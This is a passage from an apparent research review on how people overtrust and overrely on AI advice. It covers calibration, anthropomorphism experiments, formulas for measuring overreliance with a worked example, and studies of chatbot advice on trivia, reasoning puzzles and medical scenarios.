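The second measure was discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right may be perfectly calibrated on average but cannot tell which answers to check. Discrimination is measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

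| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. With GPT-3.5, their calibration error was 0.289, against 0.292 for the others.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were less confident when the wording was less certain, which is reasonable. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, the average AUC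 for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings from cases where the two happened to match, and both calibration and discrimination improved. But matched wording did not make participants more accurate when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Better-calibrated trust helps most when people can look something up or ask an expert.

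The size of the overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers spread them across levels of model confidence, so hard questions were overrepresented, and the models got only 50 to 63% right. Participants who expected the accuracy they saw in everyday use would have seemed overconfident for that reason alone. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of length, since the researchers rotated the same questions through the different styles. The models are also several generations old, so the exact gaps may not apply to current ones.

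### When stated trust and behaviour differ

A probability estimate is still a self-report. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, published in 2016 by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, tested what people do. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it first went into the wrong room. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When participants came out, the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar doorway, away from the exit they had come in by. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it make a mistake. In a small further test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most participants still did not leave by the door they knew.

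In the team's earlier experiments with simulated buildings on a screen, people tended to stop following a robot after it made a mistake. Simulations may therefore be a poor guide to how people act when there is smoke around them. But the fire experiment does not establish what participants believed. Some may have suspected a drill, or assumed that someone had put an emergency robot there for good reason.

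Maha Salem and colleagues had found a similar pattern without an emergency in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015). A home robot behaved either normally or erratically in front of 40 participants, then made odd requests, such as pouring orange juice on a plant. People rated the erratic robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its errors made little difference to whether they did as it asked. A team that used only a trust questionnaire would have wrongly expected people to be more careful with the erratic robot.

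Alan Wagner, who worked on the fire experiment, later tested the same tendency with Colin Holbrook and colleagues in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants in a simulation decided whether briefly shown targets were enemies or civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. This supports the broader finding that people follow unreliable machines under uncertainty, but it does not replicate the fire experiment, because these participants were unsure of their own judgment and had not seen the robot fail first.

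### Experiments that vary human-likeness

Researchers can test whether human-likeness causes overtrust by giving people the same information in more and less human-like forms. Liao and Sundar did this in *Chat but Verify* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 477 people. Participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

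The researchers also randomly varied how participants could check the answer. Some had no way to check it, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a verification button that let them find out whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to click it before continuing, while the rest could choose whether to click. The two styles and four kinds of checking made eight groups of about 60 people each.

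People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human intuition and judgment. They randomised the chatbot's style but not how strongly participants held this assumption, so the evidence that style affects trust is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

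The warning icon alone did not lower trust, McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State account of the study. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half did so when clicking was optional. Those people may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the group that had to click provides a better test of the tool.

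Because the information was false, higher credibility in this experiment is evidence of overtrust and not just of trust. But participants judged only false answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style also makes people more likely to accept true ones. It measured belief after one exchange and did not test whether participants would act on the advice.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found a similar result for information searches, where a warmer chatbot made people agree more with incorrect answers. Whether people checked an answer depended on the person. Some always checked and others never did, even though fact-checking tools were available.

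The effects of voice and first-person language are less consistent. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people use a simulated language model that answered in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants rated the model as more human-like and its information as more accurate when it used speech. Saying "I" also raised perceived accuracy and lowered perceived risk, but in only one of the contexts tested. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that people place more emotional trust in voice assistants with a realistic voice than in those with a synthetic one.

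Other experiments found little or no effect. Holbrook and colleagues varied how human-like their robot was, and people trusted the most human-like version only modestly more than the least human-like one. People often followed the robot's advice in every version, although the advice was random. In the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone did not significantly change how people judged a conflict.

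Human-likeness can also backfire. Akbulut and colleagues describe research in which human-like health care robots made patients ashamed and reluctant to share information. They also describe work in which people found very human-like robots repellent or threatening. A machine-like manner may increase trust in some settings, because many people assume machines are more objective than humans.

### How strong the link is

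Part of the disagreement comes from treating anthropomorphism as one thing. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Clara Colombatto and colleagues (2025) asked 410 people which mental capacities they attributed to a language model, then had them answer questions and gave them the chance to revise their answers after seeing the model's advice. People who thought the model was more intelligent took its advice much more often, while those who attributed to it more capacity for experience, such as feeling emotions, took it less often. This counts against the idea that believing a chatbot has feelings generally makes people believe its answers. But the study did not vary what the model claimed to feel, so it cannot establish that such claims would reduce trust.

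A person's general tendency to anthropomorphise, as measured by the IDAQ, is probably also a weak predictor of overtrust. Waytz and colleagues reported in *Who Sees Human?* that IDAQ scores predict how much trust people place in an agent. But in a later study of robot pets, *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, the scores explained only about 6% of the variation in how alive the robots seemed and 4% in how willing people were to have one as a companion. These outcomes are more closely related to anthropomorphism than overtrust is, so IDAQ scores would probably predict overtrust no better.

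The link from anthropomorphism to overtrust therefore seems real but modest, and it depends on the cue. A conversational or warm style can make people believe false statements, at least in a single session. The evidence for first-person language is weaker, and the evidence on believing that a system has feelings links that belief to less overtrust. Such beliefs may matter more for attachment, which develops over weeks, than for accepting wrong answers. Automated tests that count human-like phrases in a model's replies measure a possible cause of overtrust, but evaluators still need experiments with false information to find which phrases mislead people.

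## How overreliance is calculated in advice experiments

To count cases of overreliance, researchers need to know the right answer, the system's answer, and what the person would have answered alone. The last is the hardest to establish, because people who have seen the advice can no longer answer as if they hadn't. Advice experiments estimate it either by asking each person for an answer before and after seeing the advice, or by comparing a group that receives advice with one that doesn't.

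### When people see the advice

In the more common design, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, with 200 people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, could change each answer after seeing the AI's verdict, and earned 12 cents for each correct decision.

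Researchers use a participant's first answer, given before the AI's advice, to estimate what the person would have done alone. If the final answer is wrong and matches the AI's, the first answer shows whether the advice led the person to abandon a right answer or only confirmed a mistake they had already made. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference matters ethically, and researchers who record only final answers will miss it.

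In the other design, people see the advice along with the question, and a second, randomly assigned group answers without any advice. If 65% of the unaided group answer correctly but only 25% of those who receive wrong advice do, the advice lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. But the researchers can't tell which individuals it misled. If the wrong advice also made a few people suspicious enough to think harder and answer correctly when they otherwise wouldn't have, the 40-point drop would understate how many people were misled.

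Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice also has a drawback. Chatbot users rarely commit to an answer before they ask, and doing so makes people think. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) lists this step among the "cognitive forcing functions" that researchers have used to reduce overreliance. An experiment that includes it may therefore find less overreliance than ordinary use would produce. The effect may be small for some tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on predicting re-arrests that compared designs with and without this step and found no clear difference in accuracy.

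*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Twenty asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice, and four showed the advice from the start, so at least two did both.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers collect 200 yes-or-no decisions by asking for an answer before and after the advice. The figures are invented.

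| First answer | AI advice | Decisions | What people did next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80 | Kept their answer | 80 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | Adopted the advice in 48 | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | Kept their answer in 14 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Kept their answer | 0 |

People were right in 60% of cases on their own, and the AI was right in 70%. After seeing the AI's advice, people were right in 142 cases, or 71%. With ideal reliance, they would have been right whenever they or the AI had the right answer, which is 180 cases, or 90%.

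Researchers can summarise the same decisions in several ways:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 174/200 = 87% |
| Switch rate | Answers changed to match the advice ÷ first answers that differed from it | 74/100 = 74% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 46/60 = 77% |
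| Correction | Own errors corrected by right advice ÷ own errors that met right advice | 48/60 = 80% |
| Retention | Right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right answers that met wrong advice | 14/40 = 35% |

The formula for agreement does not include the right answer, so the agreement rate would still be 87% if the AI had been wrong every time and people had followed it just as often. A product team might nevertheless read the rate as a success, especially as people with the AI did slightly better than either did alone. Eight of the 22 experiments reported an agreement rate, but all eight also measured something more informative, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that did not.

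Acceptance of wrong advice is closer to overreliance, but the 77% rate overstates the effect of the advice, because in 20 of those 46 cases people had already made the same mistake. The advice introduced only the other 26 errors, which is 65% of the 40 cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Raees and Papangelis give a third formula, which divides those 26 errors by all 100 decisions where the first answer differed from the advice, giving 26%. The same behaviour can therefore produce an "overreliance rate" of 77%, 65% or 26%, so anyone comparing two studies should check which denominator each used. The 65% rate fits the definition of overreliance best, since it counts only cases where people did worse than they had done alone.

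These formulas need answers that either match or don't. When people estimate a number, such as a house price or a patient's risk, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has given the advice a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Like the agreement rate, this formula does not include the true answer. If the true answer is 45, a weight of 0.25 would have been best. The weight is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and unstable when the two are close. Only one of the 22 experiments used this formula.

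### Correction and retention

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the last two measures in the table as "relative AI reliance" (correction) and "relative self-reliance" (retention). They leave out decisions where the advice matches the person's first answer, because a person who then keeps that answer could be relying on either the AI or themselves.

Researchers report both correction and retention because improving one can worsen the other. Someone who copies every answer has a correction of 100% and a retention of 0%, and someone who ignores all advice has the reverse. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows it at random in 74% of disagreements, will average 74% correction and 26% retention. The two add up to about 100% for anyone who follows advice at random, however often they follow it. In the example the sum is 115%, so people had some ability to tell when the AI was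 wrong, but not much.

A single score can hide such trade-offs. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples increased correction but reduced retention, so averaging the two would have hidden much of the effect.

Final accuracy can also mislead. In the 200 decisions, the AI was right in 60 of the 100 disagreements. If people switched to its answer without judging whether it was right, their accuracy would rise by about one percentage point for every ten additional switches, until it reached the AI's 70%. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that following an AI more often can raise accuracy without improving people's ability to recognise its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate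 reliance by two to four points, but the paper warns against treating this as evidence that people could better distinguish right advice from wrong.

Retention is hard to measure precisely because it depends only on cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. In Schemmer's study, each participant read 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong about 8 of them. Since people judged a little over half of the reviews correctly on their own, a typical participant's retention was calculated from four or five decisions. Even with 40 such decisions, as in the worked example, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

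### Following too often, or at the wrong times

People in the example were 19 points below ideal reliance. They may have followed the AI too often, or followed it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. These problems need different remedies, and Guo and colleagues have a method for distinguishing them.

The calculation starts with the reliance level, which is how often people choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the example, this is the switch rate, 74%. The next step is to compare people's results with those of an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information and can choose only between the person's answer and the AI's.

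| Who decides | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|
| Rational baseline: always uses whichever source is better on average | 70% |
| Actual participants | 71% |
| Rational decision-maker who must follow the AI in 74 of the 100 disagreements | 83% |
| Rational benchmark: makes the best choice in each case | 90% |

The 83% is the accuracy of a decision-maker who adopts the AI's answer in all 60 cases where only the AI is right, and then has to adopt it in 14 cases where it is wrong. That leaves 166 right answers out of 200.

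The distance from baseline to benchmark, 20 points, is the most that people could add to what the AI achieves alone. Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as fractions of it:

reliance loss = (90 − 83) / 20 = 35%

discrimination loss = (83 − 71) / 20 = 60%

The remaining 5% is the improvement people made on the AI's accuracy. In this example, a warning that only made people follow the AI less often would address the smaller problem. They would gain more from help recognising which answers were wrong.

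However, the 90% benchmark applies only if people had enough information to recognise every error. If nothing on the screen distinguished good advice from bad, the rational policy would be to follow the AI in every disagreement, because it was right in 60 out of 100. A reliance level of 74% would then be underreliance rather than overreliance. Because of this uncertainty, Guo and colleagues estimate a range. For the upper limit, they treat every case as distinguishable, as in the table. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and find the best policy for each group.

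Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from the Law School Admission Test with AI advice, and adding explanations to the advice did not improve their results. The original researchers suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their results only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. Both findings are based on the upper limit, but Guo and colleagues report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

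### How the error rate drives the result

Following a system that is usually right can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI. Yet most formulas will count that decision as overreliance if the AI is wrong.

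Fok and Weld call this "outcome-graded" reliance, because it depends on how things turn out. They imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever it can be expected to outperform them.

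What a sensible person should do therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

When a person and an AI disagree on a question with two possible answers, the probability that the AI is right depends on how accurate each of them is. If the person is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's, this probability is 93% for an AI that is right 95% of the time, but only 40% for an AI that is right half the time. The person should usually switch to the AI's answer in the first case and keep their own in the second.

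Participants in an experiment often don't know which case they are in. The AI system that Schemmer and colleagues built was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. Someone who expected it to perform as well as it normally did would have followed it too often. Researchers include this many errors for a practical reason, since at an error rate of 5% most participants would see at most one wrong verdict in 16 reviews. But the error rate has a large effect on the results. The next table shows this effect for a person who is right 60% of the time and, like the people in the worked example, has a correction of 80% and a retention of 35%.

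| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60% right | 60% right |
| Person with advice | 88% right | 57% right |
| Always following the AI | 95% right | 50% right |
| Errors that the advice introduces, per 100 decisions | About 2 | About 20 |

The same behaviour makes the AI look very helpful in one experiment and slightly harmful in the other. With the better AI, a person who copied every answer would have a retention of zero, the worst possible score, but would be right more often. A study with many planted errors can estimate how people respond to a wrong answer, but its count of accepted errors is a poor guide to ordinary use. Researchers can adjust the count for the error rate they expect in practice, as in the last row of the table, but this assumes people are equally watchful at both rates. People who rarely see a mistake may check less,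 in which case 2 per 100 would be too low.

The base-rate argument is a good reason not to call people foolish for accepting a planted error, but a risk study should still include the error, because a patient who takes the wrong dose is harmed even if it was reasonable to trust the AI. Whether trust is reasonable also depends on more than average accuracy, since some mistakes do far more harm than others and people often know something about the case in front of them. Fok and Weld mention photographers who usually use automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. The argument is weakest when checking is quick. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, so even a low rate of invented cases would not justify filing a brief unchecked.

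### Writing and other open-ended work

All these measures assume an answer that people can accept or reject. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's reply may be partly right, or a matter of taste. People can also keep, rewrite or delete parts of it. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people write customer-support conversations with a language model that sometimes made things up. Some participants added the model's text to their own correct answer even when the two conflicted. The formula for retention doesn't cover this case, because these participants had neither kept their answer nor given it up.

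An alternative is to measure how closely a person's writing resembles the AI's. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared each text with the suggestion using four measures. The simplest was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. If two texts contain 100 distinct words in total and share 10 of them, their similarity is 0.10.

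| Similarity to the AI suggestion | Suggestion not shown | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Words (Jaccard) | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure (word forms and parts of speech) | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

The middle column is a baseline that compares people's writing with a suggestion they never saw. Most of the 0.676 similarity in meaning arises because everyone was writing about the same story, rather than from copying, and the increase over the baseline was not statistically significant. The other three increases were significant, though the one for words only just reached the threshold, and Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory. The effects came mainly from the analytical task, where people saw a complete answer. In the creative task they saw only bullet points, so either the kind of task or the form of the suggestion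 could explain the difference.

Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption". They had checked that the suggestions were accurate, so borrowing from them may have improved a participant's text. Similarity between the text and the suggestions can be evidence of overreliance only if the borrowed material is wrong or if borrowing defeats the purpose of the task, as it might in a school essay.

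Planting errors in the AI's text brings the measure closer to overreliance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people three tasks with a chatbot that they had instructed to give false information. Participants summarised a scientific article, planned a trip to Copenhagen, and ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. For the summary and the trip, the formula was

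overreliance = planted errors left in the final text / all planted errors.

There were 11 planted errors for the article and 20 for the trip. A weakness of this formula is that a short, vague summary will contain few errors even if its writer checked very little. Dividing by the number of planted errors each person saw would be fairer to people who asked the chatbot more questions.

For the survival task, Liu and colleagues scored each ranking by its distance from one made by experts. They subtracted each person's score without the chatbot from their score with it, then rescaled the differences so that the least affected participant scored 0 and the most affected scored 1. The rescaled scores rank participants within the study, but readers cannot compare them with results from other studies, because the most affected participant would score 1 even if the chatbot had barely affected anyone.

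Liu and colleagues also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting to see whether they could detect overreliance while people worked. In the trip task, people who retained many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who retained few did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text after pasting it. People who read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot also tended to retain fewer errors.

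These signs are correlated with overreliance, and some were seen in very few people. One pattern in the survival task, repeatedly switching back to the chatbot before ranking each item, came from a group of seven. The link between copying and overreliance is also partly automatic, because pasting a paragraph copies its errors too. If the chatbot's information had been correct, the same copying would have saved time without adding errors. A developer who sees heavy copying in an ordinary session therefore cannot tell whether the user is overrelying without checking what they copied.

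## What single-session experiments have found about overreliance

In a single-session experiment, participants spend between a few minutes and an hour answering questions with an AI system's help. Researchers then compare their answers with those of people who had no help or a different kind of help.

### Fewer "I don't know" answers

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers, and it was wrong almost every time. Any loss of accuracy among people who could consult it therefore measures the harm done by bad advice, though participants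 could not know how bad the advice was.

In each of five experiments, the team randomly decided who had access to the AI. Study 1a used the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later studies showed people one of three wrong answers that the model had given earlier. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost them nothing.

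| Study | People | "I don't know" answers, without AI → with AI | Right answers, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model, on request | 314 | 36% → 6% | Not reported |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers, on request | 310 | 44% → 3% | Not reported |
| 2: no payment for accuracy | 812 (both groups) | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2: payment for accuracy | | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3: no payment | 843 (both groups) | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
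| 3: payment, with a reminder at every question | | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4: no payment, advice shown automatically | 853 (both groups) | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4: payment, advice shown automatically | | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Some press coverage has combined figures from different studies. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from Study 1b, while the accuracy figures are averages for the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4. Only Study 2 measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the unpaid groups and from 37.7 to 73.5 in the paid ones. In that study, only 17% of the unpaid answers without AI were "I don't know", possibly because asking people to rate their confidence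 encouraged them to guess.

The fall in accuracy is better evidence of overreliance than the fall in "I don't know" answers. The latter is not proof, because someone who swaps a blank for a wrong guess is no worse off when wrong answers aren't penalized. But without payment, people who had no AI got about 18 more questions in every 100 right than people who had it, so the advice must have replaced right answers that people would otherwise have given.

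Boredom may also explain some of the missing "I don't know" answers. The researchers counted blank boxes and random typing as "I don't know", and the basic fee was 30 pence. Some people may have left boxes blank because they were bored, in which case the AI simply gave them something to type. Paying for accuracy tests this explanation, because a careless guess then costs money, and people with AI still guessed. Based on the percentages for Study 3, paid participants would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, which is close to the whole basic fee.

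Payment made people more careful. With payment, people in Study 3 asked for advice on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies. Ten cents is trivial compared with the stakes of a medical or legal decision. People would probably be more careful with more at stake, but the experiments cannot show how much more.

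The error rate is a more serious limitation. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right. People might give it up even faster because they would trust good advice more, but then most of the answers they accepted would be correct.

All the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked things up or asked another chatbot. Few people in the groups without AI seem to have done so, since they got only about 27% of the questions right. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so the participants without AI would probably have scored higher if many had copied from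 a current chatbot.

The same check limits what the accuracy figures mean, because someone who asked one of those newer models about the films would often have received a correct answer. The experiments are evidence of how people respond to wrong answers, and a newer model changes how often people get them.

### Cognitive surrender

To test for "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems that people can solve by reasoning, unlike a question about the colour of a film costume. Cognitive surrender is their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish this from deliberately handing over part of a task, as when someone uses a calculator.

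Shaw and Nave used seven reworded problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

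The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 had no chatbot. The third had 450 participants from Prolific. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one problem, which was placed at random and served as the baseline. About half also received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had got it right.

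| Right answers | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Online, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Online, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In a laboratory study by Shaw and Nave, people followed a chatbot's wrong advice on 79.8% of the problems where they opened it. They opened it on about half of the problems, so they followed it on about 42% of all those where it was set to be wrong. Accuracy fell by only about 14 percentage points. Many of those who followed the wrong advice would probably have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that tempts people anyway. The 14-point fall is the better estimate of the harm because it compares randomly assigned groups, whereas people chose when to open the chatbot and may have done so mostly when they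 were stuck.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those given both payment and feedback rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% without them. They also accepted right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. But their unaided reasoning improved too, and wrong advice still left them about 19 points below their own baseline, compared with 12 points in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Feedback may account for most of the improvement by exposing the chatbot's mistakes, and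 people who ask a chatbot for advice at home are rarely told the correct answer.

In a second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. They did worse overall than those without a time limit, but followed wrong advice about as often (72.3%, against 74.6%). Haste does not seem to be the main reason people accept bad answers.

The laboratory results help address the worry that online participants secretly used chatbots of their own. If people in a group without AI used one, their accuracy would rise and the harm from bad advice would look larger than it was, whereas the harm would look smaller if people with the faulty chatbot checked it against a better one. Both were harder to do in the laboratory, where participants worked in private cubicles on the university's computers. Without AI, laboratory participants were 45.8% accurate and online participants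 were 42.4% accurate. Secretly using a good chatbot should have pushed the online figure well above the laboratory one.

"Surrender" is a stronger word than the data justify. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave counted all of these cases as surrender but did not observe how people reached their decisions, so a participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing counts the same as one who copied the answer without reading it.

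Participants' trust beforehand predicted whether they followed wrong advice. They answered three items from the trust scale by Jian and colleagues, and in the laboratory those who scored one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of doing so. In the robot studies by Robinette and Salem, people who had seen a robot fail followed it anyway, so the link between trust and reliance may be stronger when people have not yet seen the system make an obvious mistake.

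### Good medical advice that people did not use

The errors in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) came from the models themselves rather than being planted by the researchers. Participants mainly struggled to get good advice from the models and to recognise it.

The study's 1,298 UK participants each read one or two of ten short medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever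 they would normally use at home, which was mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

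The transcripts show where the right answers were lost:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model alone, with the full scenario | 91–99%, depending on the model |
| The model's side of the conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 35% |

Poor questions explain part of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information that a doctor would have asked about. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, that gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes, such as focusing in two conversations on a single term that had little to do with the problem.

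In the second drop, participants left out a relevant condition that the model had named. This is hard to call underreliance, because they seem to have been unable to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants listed 1.3 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were right, which is little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

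Overreliance probably occurred as well. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Anyone who followed the second piece of advice but would otherwise have gone to hospital was overrelying on the model. One participant, asked to explain a decision, said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The study's data do not show how many such cases there were, because participants did not record what they planned to do before they consulted the model. Their choices of care were no worse on average than the control group's, so any harm from bad advice must have been small or offset by good advice. They listed fewer relevant conditions, which may mean that they accepted wrong suggestions, or only that they learned less from a chatbot than other people did from a medical website.

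Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced the three they tested. More medical knowledge would not necessarily have helped, since these models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given all the facts. Some models scored over 80% on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, while the people using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. A newer model could still do better by asking more questions or giving one clear recommendation. Only another study with real users could establish whether current models do this well enough.

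Participants in this study had no symptoms of their own. They had to pick out the important details from a written description, and they did not feel the fear or urgency that might change how carefully a patient describes a headache.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Since people find it hard to recognise wrong answers, the simplest remedy might be for the model's answers to express uncertainty. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. When answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers.

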